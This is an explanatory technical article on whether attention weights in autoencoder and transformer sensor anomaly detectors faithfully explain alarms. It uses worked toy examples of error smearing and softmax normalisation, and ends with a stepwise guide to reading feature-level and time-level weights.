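# Attention weights as explanations of sensor anomaly detections: whether they are faithful and how to read them

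## How an autoencoder with attention detects anomalies

Anomaly detection on sensor data means recognising, from the readings alone, that a machine or one of its instruments has stopped behaving normally. Power stations, factories and aircraft engines produce readings around the clock, and almost all of them are normal. This is partly because crews service many machines before any anomaly shows up in the sensors, as Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016) noted in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*. An engineer building a detector therefore tends to have months of healthy data and few examples, if any, of the faults it should catch.

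An autoencoder gets around that shortage because engineers train it on normal data only. It is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Engineers treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. Some recent detectors add attention, a mechanism that computes weights for the sensors and for the moments in time. Their designers often present these weights as showing which sensor set off an alarm and when.

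*Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) describes a detector for signals from six research-reactor sensors that each report once a second. The detector processes the latest 20 seconds at once. This block of 20 time steps by six sensors, called the window, holds 120 readings and slides forward one second at a time, so each reading appears in 20 successive windows. Engineers usually first rescale each sensor's readings to run from 0 to 1 so that a sensor reporting in large units doesn't dominate the rest.

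### From a window to an alarm

The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, turns the window into a short code. For example, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, 2026) used an encoder that reduced ten operating cycles of readings from 21 sensors on simulated jet engines to four numbers. The decoder, the second half, uses the code to produce one number for every reading in the original window. Training adjusts the parameters of both halves so that, over many normal windows, these numbers are as close as possible to the real readings.

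Four numbers cannot store 210 unrelated readings, so training can only succeed by exploiting regularities in the normal data. For example, two sensors may rise together, or a temperature may never jump within a second. When a window breaks those regularities, the code should represent it poorly, and the decoder's output should differ noticeably from the actual readings. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) lists this as the method's underlying assumption, but nothing in the training guarantees it. If a network reproduces a faulty window well, no alarm follows.

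Write xₜₖ for the reading of sensor k at second t, and x̂ₜₖ for the autoencoder's reproduction of it. The reconstruction error is the difference between them. Squaring all 120 errors and adding them up gives the anomaly score, a single number for the window:

S = Σₜ Σₖ (xₜₖ − x̂ₜₖ)²

Adding up only the squared errors of sensor k gives that sensor's part of the score:

Sₖ = Σₜ (xₜₖ − x̂ₜₖ)², so that S = S₁ + S₂ + … + S₆

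Many detectors divide the total error by the number of readings, which changes its scale but not the ranking of the sensors. Two published methods use the individual errors directly and don't need attention. In *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems*, Holly, Heel and colleagues (2022) located faults by listing the sensors with the largest errors once the total was high enough for an alarm. In *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks*, Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) used the errors of individual features to explain alarms about message traffic in electrical substations.

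Sánchez and colleagues set the alarm threshold at μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the normal training windows. They give 2.5 as an example value for λ. A larger λ means fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

As an invented example, suppose the autoencoder is normally off by 0.02 on every reading, so a normal window scores 120 × 0.0004 = 0.048. Suppose also that normal scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 0.075. If one sensor goes wrong for ten seconds and its reproduction is off by 0.3 at each of them, those ten readings contribute 0.9, raising the score to 0.944, far above the threshold. That sensor accounts for 0.904 of the score, and each of the other five accounts for 0.008.

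In real data, an alarm is usually weaker evidence of a fault than the example suggests. On the simplest of their four datasets, Sánchez and colleagues caught 98% of the windows labelled as degraded and raised false alarms on only 3.4% of the healthy ones. But because degraded windows made up less than 1% of the data, about four alarms in five were false.

Some anomaly scores can't be divided cleanly among sensors. Malhotra and colleagues scored how unusual a combination of errors was, given how the errors vary together on normal data. With several sensors, such a score includes products of two sensors' errors, which can't be attributed to either sensor alone.

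*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a paper on industrial control systems, separates a detector into the model that produces the errors, the rule that turns errors into a score, and the rule that turns the score into an alarm. Attention is part of the model. The score S is computed only from the readings and the decoder's reproductions of them, so an attention weight can affect S only by changing those reproductions.

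### What an LSTM's hidden state holds

Many of these autoencoders are built from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a window one second at a time. After each second the LSTM holds a list of numbers called its hidden state, a running summary of the window so far. It computes the summary for second 12 from the six readings of second 12 and the summary left over from second 11. In symbols, with xₜ for the six readings at second t:

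hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The function f uses an internal memory and three gates, which are sets of multipliers between 0 and 1. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the input gate controls whether new input alters the memory, the forget gate controls whether the memory resets to zero, and the output gate controls whether the memory affects the unit's output. Training sets the parameters used to compute the multipliers, but the multipliers themselves vary from window to window.

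The LSTM mixes the data thoroughly, which matters for reading attention weights. *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2017) gives the full equations. Each gate joins the previous hidden state and the current readings into one list and multiplies it by a matrix. Every number in the new hidden state can therefore depend on all six sensors, and on every earlier second, since h₁₂ builds on h₁₁ and so on back to the start. No number in the hidden state belongs to a single sensor or second. If sensor 3 spikes at second 4, traces of the spike may remain in h₁₂ or h₂₀, unless the forget gate has cleared them.

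Without attention, the code is the last hidden state, h₂₀. Malhotra and colleagues' decoder, also an LSTM, starts from that state and reconstructs the window in reverse order, beginning with second 20.

### Additive attention

Compressing the whole input into one final hidden state works badly for long inputs. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) addressed this problem in translation, where quality fell as sentences grew longer. Its model keeps the hidden states from all positions and gives the decoder a new weighted mixture of them for each word it produces. Detector designers have since adopted this mechanism, known as additive attention, which has three steps.

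Each item j, here a hidden state hⱼ, first receives an alignment score:

eⱼ = v · tanh(W s + U hⱼ)

Here s is the decoder's current state, W and U are matrices, and v is a list of numbers. The function tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1, and the product with v reduces the result to a single number. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₘ exp(eₘ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Finally the weights produce a mixture, the context vector, which the decoder uses:

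c = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ

Suppose six items have alignment scores of 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, giving 2.718, 1.649 and 1 for each of the last four, and divides each by their total, 8.367. The resulting weights are 0.325, 0.197 and 0.120 for each of the last four. If all six scores were equal, each item would get an even share of 1/6, or about 0.167. Raising the first two scores above zero pushes the other four weights below that share, even though their own scores stay the same, because the weights must sum to 1. If the items' values are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 for each of the last four, the weighted sum is 0.61, compared with a plain average of 0.55.

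The attention weights have no target values during training. Training an autoencoder adjusts W, U and v together with the rest of the network, only to reduce the reconstruction error on normal windows. Those windows include no faulty sensors, and the training objective does not reward identifying them.

### Weights over sensors and weights over time

In a detector with two sets of attention weights, feature-level attention compares sensors with one another, and time-level attention compares time steps. Qin and colleagues introduced this pairing in a network built for forecasting rather than anomaly detection. One of the network's tasks was to predict a stock index from the share prices of 81 companies.

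In the feature-level part of their design, applied to the six sensors, the network computes one alignment score per sensor at each second, using that sensor's readings over the whole window and the LSTM's previous state. A softmax turns the six scores into weights. The network then multiplies each sensor's current reading by its weight and passes the six scaled readings to the LSTM. It does not sum the readings at this stage, so the sensors are still separate when it applies the weights.

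The time-level part comes later. It scores the 20 hidden states, applies a softmax across the scores and adds up the states in proportion to their weights, as in the translation model. An even share is now 1/20, or 0.05. The hidden state h₁₂ summarizes seconds 1 to 12 across all six sensors, so a weight on it is not strictly a weight on second 12, although Qin and colleagues treated each hidden state as standing for its own time step. The summaries in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model were broader because a second network read the sentence backwards. Each state therefore held information about the whole sentence, concentrated on the nearby words.

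Some later designs, including the reactor detector, apply both kinds of attention to the compressed code instead of the raw readings, and compute time-level weights separately for each sensor.

### When a weight counts as an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation of an alarm is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. A heat map that highlights the sensor a technician already suspected is plausible even if that sensor had no effect on the network's output. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge consults a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation as an accurate account of how the program reached it. An explanation that convinces the judge but is unfaithful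 may be the worst case. They also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

The faulty sensor is the one that is physically broken or whose readings someone has falsified. The flagged sensor is the one that a method identifies as the source of the alarm. A faithful explanation identifies the readings that raised the detector's score, even on a false alarm, when no sensor is faulty.

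People usually want attention weights to provide an attribution, which is a score for each input that measures how much it contributed to a given output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of what is being explained. For an anomaly score, a natural baseline is a normal window. The paper also requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

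In a toy example, two sensors both normally read 1, and a tiny autoencoder stores only their average and outputs it for both. Sensor A fails and reads 3 while sensor B correctly reads 1, so the autoencoder outputs 2 for both. Each sensor has a squared error of 1, and the two contribute equally to the anomaly score of 2. But only A has changed from the normal baseline, and putting it back to 1 brings the score down to zero, so under the definition the whole attribution belongs to A. Vasili and colleagues give this spread of error from one sensor to others as a reason to look beyond reconstruction errors, and they turned to attention instead.

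Attention weights resemble attributions. Each sensor has one, they are positive and sum to 1, and the network produces them for every window without extra computation. The papers that introduced them encouraged this interpretation. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of the state it multiplies, and Qin and colleagues called their network easy to interpret. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) identified the underlying assumption that highly weighted inputs are responsible for the output, and their tests of it on text models started a long dispute.

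Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention weights are difficult to use as explanations because an attribution has to account for the whole route from input to output. An attention weight records how strongly one item enters the computation at one point, and that item may already contain information from other inputs. In the six-sensor detector, a reading affects the anomaly score through the LSTM, the code, the decoder and 120 squared differences, and the attention weight is one multiplication along the way. An engineer can see this weight for every window, but whether its size also measures how much a sensor raised the score may differ from one detector to the next.

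## Deciding what the weights are supposed to explain

An operator who asks why a detector raised an alarm may want to know why the autoencoder reconstructed the window as it did, why the reconstruction error crossed the threshold, or what went wrong in the plant. These are separate questions, and the correct answer to each can be a different sensor.

In the detectors described so far, attention acts only on the reconstruction, while the alarm depends on the reconstruction error, the gap between the reconstruction and the actual readings. For this reason, *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) requires any explanation of an alarm to be connected to this error. Its method picks out the features with the largest errors. It then uses SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, to find the inputs that affected each of those features' reconstructions.

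Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, studied the same gap in models that predict one quantity from others, such as a building's energy use from the outside temperature and humidity. They showed mathematically that three popular attribution methods, including the one Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, explain the prediction and ignore how far it is from the measured value. The explanation would be the same whether or not the energy meter's reading matched the prediction. An autoencoder is less clear-cut because its inputs are also the readings it has to match, so a faulty reading can change the attention weights. But it still computes those weights before anyone compares its output with the window.

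The physical fault lies outside the model. A thermometer that wrongly reports a rise of 20 degrees sends the network the same numbers as one that correctly reports it, and only someone with other knowledge of the plant can tell them apart. Researchers sometimes overlook this distinction between the model and the plant when they interpret weights. Vasili and colleagues describe their weights as sensitivity coefficients that highlight the data with the greatest impact on the system's internal dynamics. That describes the reactor, but the weights come from a network that reconstructs the reactor's signals.

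### Three sensors and one average

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Sensors A, B and C all normally read 1. A toy autoencoder stores only their weighted average, with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C, and outputs that average as its reconstruction of each sensor's reading. In a normal window the average is 1 and the anomaly score is zero. The table gives the result when one sensor fails and reads 3.

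| Faulty sensor | Reconstruction | Squared error of A | Squared error of B | Squared error of C | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 2.88 |
| A | 2.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 3.52 |

When C fails, it accounts for 89% of the score but has a weight of only 0.2. An engineer who goes by the largest weight would inspect A, which is healthy, while one who goes by the largest error would correctly inspect C. When A fails, its large weight pulls the reconstruction most of the way towards the false reading, so the healthy sensors B and C each account for 41% of the score and A for 18%. An engineer who goes by the largest weight would now inspect the faulty sensor, while one who goes by the largest error would inspect a healthy one. But this is little evidence that the weights can locate faults, because A has the largest weight whichever sensor fails.

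A replacement test gives the right answer both times. Setting the faulty sensor back to 1 lowers the score to zero, and setting a healthy sensor to 1 changes nothing because it already reads 1. The test is easy in this example because only one sensor is wrong and its normal reading is known exactly.

The arithmetic follows a simple rule. If a sensor with weight w is wrong by an amount f, the reconstruction shifts by wf, which gives these squared errors:

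faulty sensor: (1 − w)² f²

each healthy sensor: w² f²

The faulty sensor has the largest error only if its weight is below one half. The size of the fault doesn't affect the ranking, because f² multiplies every term.

Process engineers call this spread of error from faulty to healthy sensors smearing, and they knew about it long before anomaly detectors used attention. In *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, Alcala and Qin (2008) analysed smearing in principal component analysis, a linear method that, like an autoencoder, compresses the readings and reconstructs them. They proved that even when only one sensor fails, its squared error may not be the largest, however large the fault.

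As a remedy, they also proposed calculating, for each sensor, the correction to its reading that would reduce the score most, and ranking the sensors by the size of that reduction. If one sensor has a fault so large that normal variation is negligible, no healthy sensor can rank above it. With smaller faults this is not guaranteed, but in their simulations the method still identified the faulty sensor more often than the squared errors did.

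The proof requires only that the score be a sum of squared linear combinations of the readings, so it also covers the toy autoencoder with its fixed weights. When A reads 3, the best correction to healthy sensor B is to move it from 1 to about 2.22, closer to the false reading. That reduces the score from 3.52 to 2.44, while correcting A reduces it to zero. Some smearing remains, since changing a healthy sensor still lowers the score, but A correctly ranks first. The proof does not extend to a nonlinear network or to one that recalculates its weights for every window.

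### When the weights respond to the fault

Attention does recalculate its weights for every window, so a sensor's fault can change that sensor's weight. Suppose again that C fails and reads 3, but its weight can now differ from 0.2. The other two sensors both read 1, so it doesn't matter how they divide the remaining weight.

| Weight of faulty sensor C | Reconstruction | Anomaly score | C's share of the score | Share of A and of B, each |
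|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 3.63 | 99% | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 89% | 6% |
| 0.33 (even share) | 1.67 | 2.67 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.60 | 2.20 | 3.52 | 18% | 41% |
| 0.80 | 2.60 | 5.28 | 3% | 48% |

A detector that responds to the fault by lowering C's weight to 0.05 keeps the false reading out of the average, so it reconstructs the healthy sensors well and almost all of the error falls on C. Its largest weight is on a healthy sensor, so someone reading the weights should look for the sensor whose weight has dropped. A detector that instead raises C's weight to 0.8 has its largest weight on the faulty sensor, but the error spreads to A and B, which end up with the largest errors.

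The size of the alarm isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. In this design the score is lowest when the faulty sensor has exactly an even share of the weight, and it rises as that share grows or shrinks. Replacing C's reading with 1 still brings the score to zero in every row, because any weights that sum to 1 reproduce three equal readings exactly.

Real decoders are more flexible than this one because they produce a separate number for each sensor. A network could use a heavily weighted false reading to reconstruct the faulty sensor while barely changing its reconstructions of the others. The faulty sensor's error would then shrink without the other sensors' errors growing, and the detector might miss the fault.

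### Why training on normal data does not settle the direction

When a network is trained on normal windows, the training objective does not determine whether a faulty sensor gains or loses attention weight. The network may discount a sensor that conflicts with the rest, because it was trained on sensors that agree, or it may give more weight to an unusual reading because it stands out.

In the toy autoencoder, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 reconstruct the three sensors perfectly as long as the sensors agree, but so does any other set that sums to 1. The training error is zero in every case, so it doesn't favour any one set. Random noise in the readings could change that, but only in favour of the weights that best reproduce ordinary fluctuations. No training window contains a failed sensor, so the training error doesn't depend on whether the model would raise or lower a failed sensor's weight.

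The same holds for additive attention, where the alignment score is v · tanh(W s + U h). A faulty reading changes the hidden state h, and whether the score then rises or falls depends on the values in U and v. Training fits those values to normal windows, so the response to a faulty window is only a side effect, and retraining from a different random start could reverse it. An engineer has to test the trained detector on windows with known faults to see which way the score moves.

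Reconstructions have a similar problem outside the normal data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder trained only on normal data can perfectly reconstruct some points arbitrarily far from that data. In their simplest example, two features are always equal in normal data. The network learns to store their common value, so it also reproduces a pair of equal values a hundred times too large. They then trained small nonlinear autoencoders on artificial two-dimensional data and again found regions away from the normal points that the networks reconstructed almost perfectly.

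The toy autoencoder has this weakness too. If A, B and C all read 3, perhaps because they share a faulty power supply, the average is 3 and the score is zero, so three faulty sensors produce no alarm to explain. Bouman and Heskes's result undermines any argument that good performance on normal data determines a network's behaviour on other data, though they did not study attention weights.

### A design meant to discount outliers

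Some designers intend abnormal readings to get low weights. In *Attention Boosted Autoencoder for Building Energy Anomaly Detection*, Pydi and Advaith (2023) put an attention layer in front of an autoencoder for power consumption data. The layer compares time steps with one another and features with one another, then multiplies the input by the resulting weights. Pydi and Advaith describe a weight as a measure of how well a data point conforms to the relationships the model has learned, so an anomaly should appear as a pale patch on the attention map.

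Their first experiment fits the description. They simulated a year of hourly consumption, replaced one week with an abnormal pattern, and added an unusually high value and an unusually low one. An autoencoder without the attention layer reproduced an abnormal peak early on a Sunday. With the layer, it did not, and the attention map was lighter around the unusual values. This matches the case in the toy example where a low weight isolates the error.

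But Pydi and Advaith trained this model on data that included the anomalies. The model could therefore have learned to discount those particular values, so the result doesn't show what a detector trained only on normal data would do. They also compared models with and without the whole layer instead of changing only the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lower weights kept the peak out of the reconstruction.

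Their second experiment had the opposite result. They simulated two air conditioners that take turns cooling a room, then swapped the two for one day, so that the first was off when it should have been running. According to Pydi and Advaith, its unusually low reading caused the model to increase the time-level weights. The feature-level weights looked much the same in the normal and abnormal cases, which they explain by noting that each value was normal in itself and only the order was wrong. An engineer trying to identify the affected unit therefore could not see the swap in the feature-level weights, even though these are the weights that compare the units.

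In real data from an office building in Thailand, the model reconstructed one air conditioner's readings partly from those of another in the same zone. When one of the two is on, the model tends to reconstruct both as on. This works well while the units run together. If a fault switched on only one of them, the same dependence could produce a large reconstruction error for the unit that was correctly off.

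### Errors for the deviating sensor, attention for related ones

*Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) introduces the Graph Deviation Network, a detector for water systems that uses errors and attention for different purposes. The network forecasts each sensor's next reading from the previous five. It raises an alarm, as autoencoder-based detectors do, when its forecast differs too much from the actual reading.

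During training, the network learns a list of numbers for each sensor that summarizes how that sensor behaves. It links each sensor to the ones with the most similar lists. To forecast one sensor, it combines the recent readings of that sensor and its linked neighbours, using attention weights that sum to 1. Each sensor has its own set of weights, used only for its own forecast.

The anomaly score comes from the forecast errors. The network subtracts each sensor's median error and divides by the spread of its errors, so that sensors that are always hard to predict don't dominate. The largest result becomes the score for that moment, before some smoothing over time. Because the score is a maximum, a single sensor determines it, which Deng and Hooi call the deviating sensor. The attention weights at that moment depend only on earlier readings, so they would be the same whether the newest reading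 was normal or wildly wrong. This is a clear example of the insensitivity to deviations that Idé and Abe described.

Deng and Hooi illustrate the division of labour with an attack on WADI, a water distribution test system with 127 recorded variables. The attackers falsified a flow sensor's readings but kept them within the normal range. The network's largest forecast error was for a different variable, the status of the valve that controls the flow. The two normally rise together, so when the false flow readings rose, the network predicted that the valve status would rise too, but the valve did not move.

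As in the toy example with A as the faulty sensor, a false reading influenced the forecast of a healthy variable enough to put the largest error there. Deng and Hooi therefore treat the valve as either the attacked component or one closely related to it, and use the attention weights to find the related components. They highlight the neighbours with weights above 0.1 in the valve's forecast, which include the falsified flow sensor. An even share among the 30 neighbours and the valve itself would be about 0.03, so the highlighted weights are at least three times as large.

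The two steps together led to the right part of the plant, but they produced a short list of possible sources. Deng and Hooi knew from the test system's documentation which sensor the attackers had falsified. They also chose this one case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the true source is on such a list.

Attention contributed to detection. When Deng and Hooi gave all neighbours equal weights, the F1 score fell from 0.57 to 0.48 on WADI and from 0.81 to 0.68 on a second water dataset. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. These drops are evidence that the network forecasts better with unequal weights, but not that the largest weight belongs to the faulty sensor.

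### Detectors that compute the score from attention

In a few detectors, attention enters the anomaly score directly, so it can change the alarm even when the reconstruction stays the same. The best known is the *Anomaly Transformer* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which gives every time step in a window of 100 its own set of attention weights over all the time steps. Xu, Wu and colleagues assumed that an abnormal moment resembles mainly the moments just before and after it and has little in common with most of the series. They therefore expected the weights of normal steps to spread across the window and those of abnormal steps to concentrate nearby.

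To measure this, the network compares each step's attention weights with a bell-shaped curve centred on that step. The difference between the two is the association discrepancy, Dₜ, which is small when attention is concentrated on neighbouring steps. The score for step t multiplies the squared error by a softmax of the negative discrepancies:

Scoreₜ = softmax(−D)ₜ × Σₖ (xₜₖ − x̂ₜₖ)²

If a window contained only two time steps, with the same squared error of 0.5 and discrepancies of 1 and 3, the softmax would give them 0.88 and 0.12, and their scores would be 0.44 and 0.06. The first step, whose attention is concentrated, scores about seven times as high. *POST* (2026), which presents a later detector, says that an alarm can result from a larger error or a smaller discrepancy.

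An ordinary autoencoder's training objective contains only the reconstruction error, but Xu and colleagues added a term that pushes attention towards distant time steps. They reasoned that normal steps can attend to distant ones and still be reconstructed well, but that this is much harder for abnormal steps. The objective thus gives the weights a direct role in separating normal from abnormal steps, a role they lack in the detectors discussed above.

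Even so, the weights can't identify a sensor. They compare time steps, and the discrepancy is one number per step that multiplies every sensor's error equally. It can change which moment triggers the alarm, but each sensor's share of the score at that moment depends only on the squared errors.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on five datasets, the average F1 score was 76% using reconstruction error alone, 92% using the discrepancy alone and 95% using both. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted an entire abnormal stretch as detected if the network caught a single point in it. *LEAP* (2026) warns that this practice can inflate results and notes that published Transformer detectors rank below simpler methods on TSB-AD, a more careful benchmark. It attributes the low ranking to weaknesses in their training objectives and scores rather than to attention itself.

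*Surprised by Attention* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) presents AxonAD, a detector for vehicle data that uses an earlier stage of the attention computation than the weights. In the kind of attention it uses, each time step produces a query, a list of numbers that the network compares with similar lists from the other steps to obtain the weights. AxonAD predicts the queries from past data and measures how much the actual queries differ from the predicted ones. It puts this mismatch and the reconstruction error on a common scale and adds them to get the anomaly score.

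The mismatch is meant to catch faults in which every signal looks plausible on its own but the signals no longer fit together, such as a steering command that doesn't produce the expected sideways acceleration. On 20 benchmark series, 19% of abnormal windows had a high mismatch and a low reconstruction error. For these windows, ranking sensors by their errors would miss much of the reason for the alarm. Removing the mismatch from the anomaly score lowered F1, calculated over whole anomalous events, from 0.77 to 0.66.

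The attention weights are not part of AxonAD's score. Özer and colleagues tried adding a measure of how far the weights were from those implied by the predicted queries, but it brought no consistent improvement. The mismatch is also a single number for the whole window, averaged over the last ten time steps, with no separate value for each sensor. To connect it to a sensor, an engineer would have to change that sensor's readings and run the detector again.

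## Reading feature-level and time-level weights

An attention weight of 0.10 is twice the even share among 20 time steps, but well below the even share among six sensors. Its size means little until the reader knows which other items it competed with. An engineer with a table of weights should therefore take these steps in order:

1. Find the axis over which the weights sum to 1.
2. Compute the even share for that axis.
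3. Compare the weights with those the detector produces on normal data.
4. Establish whether anomalies raise or lower them.
5. Only then look at how large they are.

### The axis and the even share

Suppose a detector computes an alignment score for each of six sensors at each of 20 seconds, 120 scores in all. A faulty sensor has a score of 1 at five of those seconds, and every other score is 0. The weights depend on which scores the designer put into the same softmax.

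If the softmax is taken across the six sensors at each second, the faulty sensor's weight at each of the five seconds is 2.718 / (2.718 + 5), or 0.35. Each healthy sensor's weight drops from 0.167 to 0.13 at those seconds, although nothing about the healthy sensors has changed. At the other 15 seconds, all six sensors have a weight of 0.167.

If the weights are instead normalized over the 20 seconds within each sensor, the faulty sensor's weight is 2.718 / (5 × 2.718 + 15), or 0.095, at the five seconds and 0.035 at the rest. The healthy sensors have the even share of 0.05 at every second, so the faulty sensor's weight at the five seconds is almost twice the even share. An engineer who wrongly assumed that these weights summed to 1 over sensors would compare 0.095 with 0.167 and conclude that the faulty sensor had received less than an even share.

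A designer can also put all 120 scores into one softmax. The even share is then 1/120, or 0.008, and each of the five raised weights is 0.021.

The code shows which axis the weights are normalised over, because the programmer has to specify it in the softmax call. The name of the weights is not enough, because a designer may call weights "temporal" and still normalise them over sensors. Without the code, a reader can usually identify the axis by summing the weights of a few windows in each direction. If the weights don't sum to 1 in any direction, they didn't come from a plain softmax. Some of the feature-level weights that Vasili and colleagues report for the reactor detector are above 1, which no single softmax can produce.

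Transformer-based detectors need extra care because, as in the Anomaly Transformer, each time step has its own set of weights. In *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues, 2026), these sets form the rows of a square table, and only the rows sum to 1. The row for second 12 shows how much second 12 draws on each of the other seconds, while its column shows how much they draw on it, so "the weight of second 12" could mean either. The paper also describes an earlier detector, SARAD, that swaps the time and sensor axes of the window before computing attention, so its table compares sensors.

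Published weights are easy to misread without the even share, which is one divided by the number of inputs in the group. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) presents a forecasting network that weights several groups of inputs separately. In its grocery sales data, whether a product was on promotion has a median weight of 0.075 among 11 inputs from the past, below the even share of 0.091, and 0.170 among eight inputs known for the future, above the even share of 0.125. The paper highlights every weight above 0.1, including the day of the month among the future inputs, although its weight of 0.116 is below the even share. In the electricity data, the customer's identifier has a weight of exactly 1 because it is the only input in its group and softmax weights must sum to 1.

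### What each kind of weight cannot show

Adding the same number c to every score in a softmax leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor exp(c) cancels:

exp(eⱼ + c) / Σₘ exp(eₘ + c) = exp(c) exp(eⱼ) / (exp(c) Σₘ exp(eₘ)) = aⱼ

Weights normalised over time therefore can't show that a sensor's score has risen equally at every second of the window, and weights normalised over sensors can't show that all the sensors' scores have risen equally. The table applies this to the six-by-20 example.

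| Scores raised from 0 to 1 | Weights normalised over sensors | Weights normalised over time |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, 5 seconds | 0.35 for that sensor and 0.13 for the others at those seconds | 0.095 at those seconds and 0.035 at the rest, for that sensor only |
| One sensor, all 20 seconds | 0.35 for that sensor and 0.13 for the others throughout | 0.05 everywhere |
| All six sensors, 5 seconds | 0.167 everywhere | 0.095 at those seconds and 0.035 at the rest, for every sensor |

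The second row could be a slow drift or a stuck sensor, and the third could be a power dip that disturbs every instrument at once. A single softmax over all 120 scores would show both, and would miss only a rise in every score in the window.

Time-normalised weights can also fade while a fault continues. Suppose a sensor fails permanently, with a score of 1 at every faulty second. When the first faulty second enters the window, its weight is 0.125. Once the window contains ten faulty seconds, each has a weight of 0.073, and when the fault fills the window, each has 0.05. On a heat map, the fault appears to fade over 20 seconds, although the sensor's readings are as wrong as before.

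Competition affects weights normalised over sensors too. If three of the six sensors have a score of 1, each gets 0.24 instead of 0.35, so a fault can look milder because other sensors failed with it. The ratio between two weights in the same softmax is free of this effect, as it depends only on the difference between their scores:

aᵢ / aⱼ = exp(eᵢ − eⱼ)

A raised sensor has 2.72 times the weight of an unraised one whether one sensor or three have failed, so ratios are safer than raw weights for comparing two alarms. However, ratios can't recover a shift that has already cancelled out.

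### Normal data and the direction of change

The even share is a rough reference point, because a detector may always give some sensors more weight. If a sensor's weight drops from its usual 0.30 to 0.22 during an alarm, the weight has fallen by about a quarter but is still above the even share of 0.167. Another sensor's weight might rise from 0.08 to 0.15, nearly doubling but staying below the even share.

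The normal spread of a weight matters as much as its normal level. In the grocery data, the middle 80% of weights range from 0.111 to 0.240 for the month as a future input, but only from 0.072 to 0.078 for past promotions. A weight of 0.20 would therefore be ordinary for the month, while 0.085 would be unusual for past promotions. A detector needs a record of the normal level and spread of each sensor's weights. The record should come from normal windows in the same operating mode as the alarm, because a reactor may produce different weights when starting up than when running steadily.

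The *Temporal Fusion Transformers* paper also reduces the comparison to a single distance between the current weights p and the average weights q:

distance = √(1 − Σⱼ √(pⱼ qⱼ))

The distance is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It is 0.17 between the faulty sensor's time-normalised weights, in the first row of the table, and equal weights at every second. When applied to stock market volatility, the distance peaked around turbulent periods such as the 2008 financial crisis. The average used there covered the whole training period, including turbulent years, but an engineer checking a detector would want an average over normal windows only. The distance also doesn't show whether weights rose above the average or fell below it.

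A weight alone does not show whether the data it applies to is normal or abnormal, and published detectors differ on which of the two a high weight marks. *A Deep Neural Network for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (the 2018 paper that introduced the MSCRED detector) compares average time-level weights in normal and abnormal periods at a power plant. The detector's attention covers five successive steps, so equal weights would each be 0.2. The oldest steps had lower weights in abnormal periods than in normal periods. Those steps tended to be recorded before the trouble began, so a low weight marked the healthy part of the sequence.

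In MSCRED, older normal steps lose weight when the latest step is abnormal, because each step is scored by the dot product of its hidden state and the latest one, which is generally higher when the two states are similar. In the reactor detector, by contrast, Vasili and colleagues found that low time-level weights marked the falsified readings, so applying one detector's rule to the other would identify the wrong seconds.

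The engineer has to test with known faults whether a faulty sensor gains or loses feature-level weight. Qin and colleagues added 81 randomly shuffled series to their 81 share prices, and the network gave the real series larger weights than the shuffled ones. This doesn't establish that a sensor loses weight when it breaks after training and falls out of step with the others, because the shuffled series were present during training and the network could learn that they were useless. The direction may also vary with the type of fault, as it did in Pydi and Advaith's two experiments.

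### What averaging hides

Each reading has up to 20 weights, one for each window that contains it. Published charts usually average them, and some averages can remove what the engineer is looking for.

Averaging time-normalised weights over the window is the worst way to rank sensors, because every sensor gets the same average. Each sensor's 20 weights sum to 1, so their mean is 0.05 in every window.

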